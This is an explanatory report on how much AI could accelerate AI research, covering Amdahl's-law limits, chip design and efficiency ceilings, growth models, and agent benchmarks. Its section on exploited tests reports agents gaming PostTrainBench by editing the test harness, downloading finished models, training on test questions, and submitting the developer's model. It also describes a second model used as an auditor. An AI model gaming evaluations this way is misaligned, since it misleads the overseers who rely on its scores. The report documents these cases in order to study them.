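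The method works less well where an answer takes months to check. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two AI systems for biomedical research, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin. Both took hours to do work that would take a research team weeks or months, including reading the literature and refining hypotheses. Robin identified a candidate treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. But someone still has to test a candidate in cells, animals and patients. If a drug took ten years to develop and six months of that was reading and thinking, doing that part instantly would save 5 percent of the time.

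This limit applies much less to software than to medicine, so it is a weak argument against fast algorithmic progress. But it could keep that progress narrow. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI quickly gets better at the skills that improve algorithms, but only slowly at skills that depend on scarce data from the rest of the economy. Algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate for a long time with little effect on anything else.

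### Growth spurts

AI will probably be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts. They illustrate it with two processes whose computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A is given by:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose two processes cost 50 dollars each, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one ten times more efficient cuts the total from 100 dollars to 55, which makes the whole 1.8 times as efficient. Another tenfold improvement cuts the total to 50.50 dollars, a gain of 9 percent, and a third gains less than 1 percent. AI may still be making discoveries as fast as before, but they apply to a process that now accounts for very little of the total cost. Progress picks up again only if AI starts to improve the other process.

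A spurt can also end because a process reaches its own limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernel code, which carries out basic operations on a chip. If the code already runs at 50 percent of maximum efficiency, even a perfect programmer can only double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go, so the size of a spurt depends on which kind of algorithm AI is good at improving.

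Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest early gains where checking an improvement takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster. Finding a better basic design is harder to automate because testing one properly can take a large training run. A related model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compares an AI agent to a robot picking apples. *Does AI speed up research?* describes the robot as able to pick all the apples up to a certain height, including some that people had missed, but none above its reach. Returns fall sharply once the robot has picked the apples it can reach.

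A more capable agent has a longer reach, which could start another spurt, and a series of spurts might look like steady acceleration for some time. In the example with two processes, a company whose costs fell from $100 to $55 could not tell from that drop alone that the next tenfold improvement to the same process would save only another $4.50.

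## How far AI could speed up chip design and manufacture

More and better chips would ease the shortage of computing power for experiments, but there is a limit to how much sooner AI could deliver them. Even if design took no time, a new chip would reach users only about 2.5 to 4 times sooner, because people would still have to manufacture, test and install it. Efficiency gains are also limited. By one estimate, chips using present transistor technology could become at most about 200 times more energy-efficient than Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023.

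### From idea to data centre

A chip starts as an architecture, a plan of what the processor does and how its main parts fit together. Engineers turn the plan into a detailed description of the circuits, check it in simulation, and convert it into a layout that shows every transistor and wire. "Tape-out" is when they send the finished layout to the manufacturer.

A leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months and costs well over $400 million to get to tape-out, according to Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) in *Design Conductor*. They give no source for these numbers, and they work for Verkor, a startup that builds AI for chip design and so benefits if ordinary design looks slow. But HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip To Bring The Heat* gives a similar time of two to three years.

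Most of the work of designing a chip is thinking, but checking the design also takes a lot of computing power. Engineers cannot fix a faulty circuit with a software update, so they simulate the chip at length before it is manufactured. Krishna and colleagues note that checking often takes more than half of the budget and that the simulations are slow.

After tape-out, most of the work is physical. The manufacturer makes masks, which carry the circuit pattern, and produces a first batch of chips. Engineers test these in a laboratory, and if they work, the factory makes more and technicians install them in data centres.

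Jalapeño, OpenAI's first in-house chip, gives a rough idea of how long chip design and manufacture take. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, report that design work began in mid-2024 and reached tape-out about 16 months later, which would be autumn 2025. Axios reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had begun testing the chip and planned to use it for customers later that year (*OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip*, 2026). The steps after tape-out would therefore take about a year if OpenAI kept to its plan.

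Some improvements also need a new manufacturing process, which engineers develop by making and measuring test chips. A large increase in output needs new factories and data centres. A new process or factory takes about three years and a data centre one to two, though these figures are round assumptions, not measured averages. AI could help plan all of these, but most of the time goes into physical trials, construction and installing equipment.

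### What happens if design takes no time

The table uses Jalapeño's figure of one year after tape-out and removes all design time. In the last row, a company builds a factory while its engineers design the chip.

| Case | Months from start to use | Months with instant design | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño, 16 months of design | 28 | 12 | 2.3 times |
| Fast conventional design, 18 months | 30 | 12 | 2.5 times |
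| Slow conventional design, 36 months | 48 | 12 | 4 times |
| 36 months of design during a 36-month factory build | 48 | 48 | none |

Krishna and colleagues predict that AI will reduce the time to tape-out for the most complex chips to between 3 and 6 months. That would make design six times faster, but production and testing would take another year, so the whole cycle would be only 2 to 2.7 times faster. Speeding up design further would then achieve little, as Amdahl's law implies.

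The pace of progress depends on more than the length of the cycle. A company can work on several generations at once and release a chip every year even if each takes three years. But the speed of a feedback loop in which new chips help to design better ones does depend on cycle length, because a chip can't run AI researchers until it has been made. Companies could also use cheap design work to try many more designs before each production run, which might make each generation better without making it arrive sooner.

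AI could also save some time after a chip's design goes to the factory. If engineers discover a serious bug after the first production run, they may need new masks and another run. Better checking would avoid some of these repeat runs. It would also save money, as Krishna and colleagues put the cost of a mask set for a 2-nanometre process at more than $30 million. AI can also help engineers get the first chips working, which OpenAI says its models did for Jalapeño. Neither use of AI would remove the time a factory needs for a single production run.

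### AI in chips that companies have manufactured

Google's AlphaChip places a chip's circuit blocks, a task called floorplanning, and learns by trial and error to produce better layouts. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that Google had used AlphaChip for the previous three generations of its TPUs, the AI chips it designs for its own data centres, according to *Silicon is starting to design silicon* on the technology news site Tom's Hardware. People still decided what the chips should do.

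Chip-design researchers outside Google have disputed AlphaChip's advantage, arguing that older placement methods do as well or better. Google replied that the researchers' tests left out the system's training on earlier chips and gave it too little computing power. The dispute matters for anyone choosing design software, but much less for the speed of hardware progress. If floorplanning took two months of a four-year cycle, doing it instantly would shorten the cycle by about 4 percent.

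Jalapeño is a better test because AI contributed to more of the work. OpenAI says that the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out and that its models helped speed this up. Shan and colleagues' figure of 16 months is longer because they start counting when OpenAI began hiring the team. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* confirms that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has made the chip on a 3-nanometre process.

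OpenAI also reported that AI improved on human designs for individual circuits, by 56 percent for a multiplier, 21 percent for a circuit that multiplies and sums lists of numbers, and 10 percent for one that keeps running totals. AI also made two kinds of computing unit 8 and 10 percent smaller. These gains apply only to parts of the chip, so the chip as a whole improved by less than 56 percent.

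Nobody knows how much longer Jalapeño would have taken to design without AI. Help from Broadcom, an experienced chip company, and close work between OpenAI's hardware and software engineers may also have sped up the design. Tom's Hardware says it is unclear how extensively the companies used AI. Even if AI accounted for the whole difference between Jalapeño's nine months and the usual two to three years, it would have made design about three to four times faster.

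AI tools are also widespread elsewhere in the industry. By 2024, the design-software companies Cadence and Synopsys had announced that customers had used their AI-enhanced tools to complete hundreds of chips. Yet the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown at about the same rate since 2023 as before. Those tools mostly optimised single steps, so this trend is weak evidence of what more capable agents could do.

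### Agents that design whole chips

Several startups have since built AI agents that turn a written description into a complete chip design. In December 2025, Verkor's Design Conductor, a program that coordinates existing language models, received a 219-word description of a simple processor. In 12 hours it designed the circuits, tested them against a simulator and produced a layout ready for a factory.

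The processor reached 1.48 gigahertz, short of its 1.6 gigahertz target, and performed about as well as a low-end Intel processor from 2011. Kundu, in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*, notes that Verkor had tested it only in simulation. The layout also used an academic model of a 7-nanometre process, not the rules of a real factory.

Krishna and colleagues describe some of the system's mistakes. It once confused hardware with software, assuming that a circuit would run faster if its code had fewer dependent lines. Measurements from the design tools exposed the error, but correcting it took time. The researchers also found that the system sometimes designed much slower processors when the description omitted one performance requirement. They still expect experienced architects to guide such systems.

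A few months later, the same team reported much larger designs. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an AI accelerator (a chip specialised for AI calculations) with 5,129 arithmetic units, which the improved system designed in about 80 hours. The chip implements TurboQuant, a Google method for compressing a language model's working memory. Google announced the method on 24 March 2026 and Verkor's paper appeared on 7 May, so hardware design can now follow a new algorithm within weeks.

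The result was a layout for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Verkor does not report a manufactured version. Verkor also instructed the system to leave out all error handling, so the task was easier than designing a commercial product.

Computing power limited how thoroughly the system could check its work. Verkor had too few simulation servers to run the full test model on more than 64 tokens of text at once. With more servers or special testing hardware, the team could have tried around 32,000. A faster designer still has to wait for tests like these, which matter more as designs become more complex.

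Architect Labs, another startup, claims that its agents produced an accelerator called Redwood in less than two weeks from a specification by two human architects. Redwood runs AI models on an FPGA, but the company had not sent the design to be manufactured as a chip when Tom's Hardware described it. The claim that Redwood does 3.4 times as much work per watt as a small Nvidia computer depends on a projection of how the chip would perform if Samsung made it.

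*AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) describes a more ambitious attempt, in which agents designed both the architecture and the circuits of a processor called Frostbite. In simulation, Frostbite delivered 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional processor core, or 3.83 times on the 15 workloads without AI tuning. A simple core is easy to beat, and nobody had manufactured Frostbite to check the result.

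| System | What AI did | Reported time | Manufactured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | Arranged circuit blocks | Part of a longer design process | Yes, in Google's TPUs |
| Jalapeño | Helped optimise and check circuits | 9 months to tape-out, with human engineers | Yes |
| Design Conductor | Simple processor, from description to layout | 12 hours | No |
| Design Conductor 2.0 | AI accelerator, laid out for an FPGA | About 80 hours | No |
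| Redwood | Circuits, checking and basic software | Under two weeks | No, runs on an FPGA |
| Frostbite | Architecture and circuits | Not comparable | No |

If a small team would have taken six months to design the processor that the agent designed in 12 hours, the agent was several hundred times faster. But that speedup is for one simple design and doesn't cover production. The manufactured chips with the most AI involvement have much smaller documented gains, and people did a large part of the work on them.

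### How much more efficient chips can become

Energy efficiency is a good measure of the room left in hardware because it determines how much computation a fixed supply of power can support. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all current processors. They added up the energy of switching transistors and of charging the wires between them:

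energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the heat from one switch, N is the number of switches per arithmetic operation, and L is the average length of wire that each switch charges. C is the wire's capacitance per unit of length, which measures how much charge it needs, and V is the voltage.

Voltage matters most in the second part because it is squared. Reducing it from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut the energy for the wires 49-fold, but transistors become slow and unreliable at such low voltages. Capacitance has hardly changed for 15 years. The researchers gave each quantity a plausible range and sampled thousands of combinations to get a distribution for the limit.

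The central estimate of the limit is 207 times as many operations per joule as the H100 achieves. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, so the range within one standard deviation is about 40 to 1,000 times. If the logarithm of the limit follows a bell curve, there is roughly a one in six chance that a thousandfold gain is possible.

Ho and colleagues also report that the energy efficiency of graphics processors has been doubling about every 2.7 years. At that pace, the 207-fold gain would take 21 years. It would take two years at ten times that pace and about a week at a thousand times that pace. Sustaining the thousandfold pace for longer than about a week would require a different technology.

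The cost of computation could fall by more than the 207-fold gain in energy efficiency, because a chip costs more than the electricity it uses. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. If chips became free and used as much power as before, computation would cost one-eleventh as much. Combined with the 207-fold efficiency gain, this would make computation about 2,300 times cheaper, which is still far less than a long period of progress at a thousand times the usual rate would require.

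### The Landauer limit

Landauer's principle limits the energy efficiency of any computer that discards information, even one with better transistors than today's. Erasing one bit releases at least k × T × ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) notes that cooling a computer with liquid nitrogen lowers it by less than a factor of five.

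The remaining gain depends on how many bits an operation has to erase. Ho and colleagues assume that an efficient chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation. If every switch erased one bit using the least energy the Landauer limit allows, and wires used no energy, the chip would be 5,000 to 500,000 times as energy-efficient as the H100.

| Limit | Gain over the H100 | Compared with a thousandfold gain |
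|---|---|---|
| Present transistor technology, central estimate | 207 times | About 5 times too small |
| Present technology, range of one standard deviation | 40 to 1,000 times | Just reached at the top |
| Landauer limit with 3,000 erased bits per operation | About 5,000 times | 5 times larger |
| Landauer limit with 30 erased bits per operation | About 500,000 times | 500 times larger |

Practical computers would fall short of the last two rows, because storing a bit reliably takes perhaps 10 to 100 times the minimum energy. Reversible computing could avoid the limit. Every input to a reversible computer can be reconstructed from the output, so the machine erases nothing and its circuits can recover most of the energy. This approach would require a substantial redesign of circuits, and Ho and colleagues exclude it, along with analogue computing and designs that compute inside the memory.

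Some of these limits don't apply to Chen and colleagues' goal of a thousandfold gain in efficiency, because it includes gains from software. If present transistors allowed a 207-fold gain, software would need to provide only about a further fivefold gain. AI might also find a way to make reversible computers practical, but they would need new manufacturing processes, and developing those is among the slowest steps in the cycle.

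### When software, hardware and the economy feed one another

A slow hardware cycle might still contribute to explosive growth if it reinforces progress elsewhere. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one field makes research in other fields more productive. Better software makes AI researchers more capable, for example, and better chips let more of them run. The model also includes an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

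In this model, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising, if the technological and economic feedback loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to research. No single field has to meet this condition alone, so automating software research could cause explosive growth even if r for software is below 1.

A simplified example with software and chips, leaving out the economic loop, shows how this works. Suppose the AI workforce is proportional to software quality times chip performance. If f is the fraction of research in a field that AI does, growth is explosive when:

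r(software) × f(software) + r(chips) × f(chips) > 1

If r is 0.96 for software, the estimate based on OpenAI's spending, and 5 for chips, then fully automating software research without automating any chip research gives a sum of 0.96, and growth doesn't explode. Automating 5 percent of chip research as well adds 0.25 (5 × 0.05), which raises the sum to 1.21.

The 5 percent has a modest direct effect. In this example, a thousand times as many AI researchers would increase the effective research effort on chips by about 40 percent. That can still be enough to cross the threshold, because software is already close to it and chips have responded strongly to research in the past.

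Davidson and colleagues simulated the same degree of automation, 100 percent in software research and 5 percent in other sectors, using a model calibrated to trends in AI progress. The model reached a singularity (infinite growth) within six years.

The conclusion depends heavily on r for software. If it is 0.96, chips need an r of only 0.8 for growth to explode in the simplified example. If it is 0.6, as it would be if algorithmic efficiency only doubled each year, chips would need an r of 8. That is higher than the historical figure of 5, which is itself probably too high. The economic loop lowers these requirements, but whether growth explodes would still depend mainly on r for software, which nobody has measured well.

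### Factories, memory and power

The feedback condition compares the strength of the loops but doesn't account for how long each round takes. If a factory takes three years to build, only two rounds fit into the six years of the simulation. To reach the 207-fold efficiency gain, each round would have to make chips about 14 times as efficient. If existing factories could make every new design, and each generation took no time to design and a year to produce, six generations would fit. Each would then have to be 2.4 times as efficient as the last.

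The first case is very hard to believe, and the second is conceivable but extremely fast. Hardware couldn't reach infinity in either case, because Ord's point about a minimum time between generations applies to chips too. The simulation is therefore better evidence that growth could accelerate than that it would accelerate within six years.

Shortages also weaken the economic loop. Krishna and colleagues noted in May 2026 that memory was in short supply. AI accelerators need large amounts of it, so a company with a better processor design cannot install more working computers if it has no memory for them. When memory factories are at capacity, extra spending at first mostly raises prices, and supply increases only after companies build more factories.

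Companies can relieve a memory shortage faster with software than by building new factories. TurboQuant, for example, cuts the memory a model's working data takes up by a factor of 4.3. But this is a one-time saving, and the model's other data takes up as much memory as before.

Power is a similar constraint. Chen and colleagues warn that demand for computing and energy could outpace the infrastructure for them. If the supply of electricity for data centres stopped growing, total computation could rise only as fast as energy efficiency, which could improve at most about 207-fold in the central estimate for present transistors. New power plants and grid connections would allow more computation, but they also take years to build. Automating 5 percent of research in other sectors would do little to shorten that time, since most of the delay comes from construction.

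## What AI systems achieve on optimisation and research tasks

AI systems already outperform skilled people at some AI research tasks, mostly those where a computer can score every attempt. Measured gains range from a 1 percent cut in the training time of Google's Gemini models to a 52-fold speedup of one small training program. On open research questions, AI agents have done all the programming but still produced papers that experts rejected. None of these tests measures a progress multiplier, but they help to estimate how much of research AI could take over. That share matters because, under Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain.

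### Searching for better code

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name that improves computer programs by trial and error. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts the system may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve picks a few earlier versions from a database and sends them, with their scores, to a language model, which suggests changes. It then runs each changed version, scores it and adds it to the database. Versions with high scores become the starting point for more changes.

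A search can require thousands of suggestions. Many don't work, but this does little harm because a faulty version fails the tests and gets a low score. AlphaEvolve saves computing power by running quick tests first and harder ones only on versions that pass.

Google used the system on its own computers and on some problems in mathematics:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rule that assigns jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing power |
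| Code that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training | 23% faster, which cuts training time by 1% |
| FlashAttention, code for a central step in running a Transformer | 32% faster |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU | Removed unnecessary bits |
| Method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 48 multiplications instead of 49 |

A sizeable gain in one part of a process can be a small gain overall. If a 23 percent speedup of the matrix code saved 1 percent of Gemini's training time, that code must have accounted for about 5 percent of training time. Even infinitely fast matrix code would have cut training time by only about 5 percent. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a 1 percent saving equals about three days of progress at that rate.

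The new way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices was the first improvement for that case in 56 years, although it saves only 2 percent of the multiplications. The change to the TPU circuit was correct, but design software used later in the process found it independently, so the chip would probably have been the same without AlphaEvolve.

AlphaEvolve may have saved more engineering time than computing time. Novikov and colleagues report that tuning the matrix code took days of automated experiments instead of several months of engineering. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the earlier time as weeks. Going from weeks to days is very roughly a 7-fold speedup, and from months to days roughly 30-fold. Either would be impressive for this task, but it is one of many in building a model. Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far moderate and estimate that such improvements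 take months to feed into a better AlphaEvolve.

Other groups have had similar results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, so the method does not seem to depend on Google's private tools. *AI-Driven Research at Berkeley* reports on ten research problems in networking, databases and other computer systems. AI search found most of the solutions in under eight hours for less than $30 each.

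The Berkeley group also developed a system whose code for graphics processors ran 2.1 times as fast, on average, as code from an earlier AI search method. This comparison shows that the search methods are getting better, but not how much the code improved on the best human work.

### A 52-fold speedup on one program

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

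The AI-written program therefore runs about 13 times as fast as one a person could write in a working day. Anthropic does not report how far a person would get in a month, so people might do better than the human figure with more time.

A 52-fold gain on one program is a one-time change in level, which is very different from a progress multiplier of 52. If AI made training the largest models 52 times more efficient, that would equal about 3.6 years of progress at a threefold gain per year. But to sustain a progress multiplier of 52, AI would have to keep finding such improvements, and the second 52-fold gain would be much harder to find than the first.

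Anthropic warns that the speedup also varies a lot with how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a speedup of real training. Companies spend heavily on training their largest models, so specialists have already removed much of the waste from that code. AlphaEvolve's 1 percent saving on Gemini is probably a better guide to what AI could save on such code in 2025. Newer models might save more, though some of this code may already be near its limit.

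Even if experiments really ran 52 times faster, research as a whole would speed up by less, because experiments are only part of the work. By Amdahl's law, a project that spent half its time on experiments would go less than twice as fast.

Comparing models is more informative because the task stayed the same. In less than a year, the gain rose from slightly below what a person achieves in a day to far above it. AI labour can therefore already replace a lot of human labour in one part of research, optimising code inside a well-defined experiment.

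### Research engineering under a time limit

Researchers have also built tests that involve more of the work of developing AI. An early one, RE-Bench (2024), has seven automatically scored machine-learning engineering problems and was designed to compare AI agents with human experts under time limits (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*).

The public competition to train a small version of GPT-2 has become another such test. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark based on the competition, in which the best agents recovered only 46 percent of the speedup that people had achieved, even with hints. According to Kirgis and colleagues, by 2026 the company Prime Intellect reported that its agents had exceeded the human baseline in a large automated search.

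Rank and colleagues tested a different part of AI development, called post-training. After its initial training, a language model can continue a text but is bad at following instructions, so developers train it further to make it useful. In PostTrainBench, an AI agent has ten hours and a single H100 chip to raise the score of one of four small models on one of seven tests. The agent can use the internet but gets no starter code or training data. The human baseline is the version of each model that its developer released after post-training.

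The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, raised the models' weighted average score from 7.5 to 23.2 percent, compared with 51.1 percent for the developers' own versions. Much of the gain may have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format, since they scored 18.1 percent before the agent trained them when the prompt included a few worked examples. Rank and colleagues expect that better formatting and instruction-following alone could bring scores to around 30 percent.

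AI agents sometimes outperform a model's developers on narrow targets. In ten hours, an agent running on GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma model to score 89 percent on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67 percent for Google's version. But Google was building a general-purpose model, while the agent could ignore everything except that test. The result therefore doesn't show a speedup of a hundred times or more, even though developers typically spend thousands of chip-hours on post-training.

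The agents also showed little inventiveness. Nearly all of them used the most common method, training the model on example answers, and spent their effort choosing data and settings. Many stopped well before the ten hours were up.

Agents running on newer models do better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5 percent on one of the four small models, compared with 44.8 percent for the developer's version. These scores are not comparable with the four-model averages, but the gap on this model is fairly small. The agent was ahead on calling functions (93.5 percent against 84) and furthest behind on creative writing (about 14 percent against 49).

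Part of the gap may also come from the software around the language model. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several recent systems that improved PostTrainBench results by giving the agent a more structured procedure. One of them separates planning, data preparation, training and evaluation.

METR's time horizons cover a wider range of tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. By Anthropic's account, it rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later, and it has recently doubled every four months. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR can measure with its present tasks. The time horizon doesn't measure how quickly the AI finishes a task or how much the result advances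 a field. At a 50 percent success rate, someone also has to find out which results to use. If the time horizon doubles, the progress multiplier therefore doesn't necessarily double.

### Scores that came from exploiting the test

An agent that is scored automatically can raise its score without doing the task. In early trials of PostTrainBench, a Codex agent edited the testing software to inflate its results, and a Claude agent downloaded a finished model instead of training the one it had. Rank and colleagues then tightened the instructions and used another language model to look for violations.

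Violations continued, and some were harder to see. An agent running on MiniMax M2.5 copied all 448 questions of a science test into its training data ten times. Claude Opus 4.6 copied problems from a programming test, changing the function names but keeping the logic and test cases. After several failed training attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's own version of the model.

Rank and colleagues found these cases by having the second language model read each run's code, training scripts and data. Some were easy to spot because the agents had labelled the copied questions in their comments. In the extended evaluation, the second model flagged contaminated training data 23 times across five agents, including 12 times in 84 runs of Opus 4.6, the agent with the highest average score. Each flagged run received the untrained model's score.

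The audit can miss violations and raise false alarms. This matters for the 89 percent score on calling functions because the public copy of that test includes a file that is labelled as training data but contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on it. The comparison with Google's 67 percent is valid only if the audit was right to clear the run that scored 89 percent.

These agents produced false scores for ability, and timing tests can also give false results. A program could appear a hundred times faster because it returns a stored answer or skips a calculation that the checks don't cover. A large speedup is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement unless the program's outputs are also checked thoroughly. For AlphaEvolve's FlashAttention code, Google compared the outputs with those of the original program on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that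 the final version was correct for every possible input.

### Experiments that agents design themselves

The tasks so far mostly involved improving something that already existed, but Anthropic also gave Claude agents a research problem, to find out how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0 percent, where the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, to 100 percent, where it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of that gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

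The agents designed all the experiments themselves, which is a significant step beyond tuning code. But they had about ten times as much working time as the two people, who put in perhaps 80 hours over a week. The agents' result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

A later project from the Anthropic Fellows Program, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), repeated the approach on ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery. Agents proposed training methods and data, and public benchmarks measured whether each behaviour became rarer. The best methods significantly reduced all ten behaviours while largely preserving the model's other abilities. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, and on models up to 4.7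 times larger.

The project also asked 28 experienced researchers to devise methods for the same benchmarks, and theirs did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help. However, each person had at most eight hours and produced a one-shot method, and the comparison is with the strongest of the agents' methods. This result is good evidence that agents can search well for a fix when a benchmark already measures the problem, but much weaker evidence that they are better researchers.

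### Open-ended research

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI on research tasks that had no automatic score. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it has seen before. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write a paper, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

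They rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, so good papers after six days would have suggested a speedup of ten times or more on a whole research project.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents without human help on the research itself, though people did fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Kirgis and colleagues had asked collaborators beforehand how the agents might fail, and nine of the eleven who answered expected them to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

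The agents' research decisions were much worse. They began with ideas similar to the original authors' but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both spent less than half of their money for the model.

The agents had other AI systems review their drafts, and these reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later criticised. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although changing the experiments would have been better. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of review. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, failed in much the same way.

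Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the faults were obvious, and both papers even exceeded the conference's page limit. The results are fairly convincing evidence of what these agents could do in mid-2026, but little evidence of how long the weakness will last.

Anthropic has tested models on smaller research decisions. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the human's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. This sample favoured the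 models, because Anthropic had deliberately picked moments where the human chose poorly. On 127 other moments where the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

How much this weakness limits the speedup depends on how AI progress happens. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer are years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Agents are already good at that. Kirgis and colleagues write that nobody knows how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended research and how much on improving a known score. If most of it is improving a known score, agents could speed up AI development considerably even if they still write bad papers. But even a small share of decisions left to humans would prevent a thousandfold speedup.

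### Where the gains are large

The biggest gains have come where the starting point was poor. In PostTrainBench, Opus 4.6 raised the average score on calling functions from 1.5 to 75.9 percent, because the untrained models could hardly produce a valid answer. The UC Berkeley group reports that one of its agents rewrote its own software overnight and cut its running costs by 98 percent, presumably because the first version was very wasteful. The matrix code for Gemini, which experts had already tuned, became only 23 percent faster.

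Checking each attempt also has to take relatively little computing, because these systems succeed by making many attempts. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing to score one version of a program. At that rate, a thousand versions take 100,000 hours, or about 11 years on a single machine, so Google spreads the work over many machines. Testing a new basic design for an AI model can take a large training run, and no company can afford a thousand of those.

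Some research has no reliable score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of AI safety research are hard to check, so automated researchers could produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. More attempts would not help in that case, because nobody could tell which had succeeded.

When a task can be scored, people usually have to create the score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied mathematicians and other experts using AlphaEvolve and found that they spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead the system to valid solutions. If that preparation takes three months, cutting the search from a month to a day makes the whole project only about a third faster.

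## Trials and field studies of people working with AI

Studies of software developers who use AI have found effects ranging from a 19 percent slowdown in early 2025 to about twice as many code changes in 2026. Large gains in writing code have so far produced much smaller gains in finished software. Nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary programming, which is only one part of AI research.

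### METR's trial with early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers. They had an average of five years of experience with their open-source projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code.

The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each. METR then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

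Fixing the list of tasks in advance avoids the common problem of mistaking more lines of code or more jobs for higher productivity. People with AI tools may write longer code or split one job into several, which would raise these counts even if they got no more work done.

Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Economists had predicted a cut of 39 percent and machine-learning experts 38 percent. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so they mainly misjudged how AI affected their speed.

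Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its work. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and how well the developers knew them. The slowdown was greater on the tasks they knew best.

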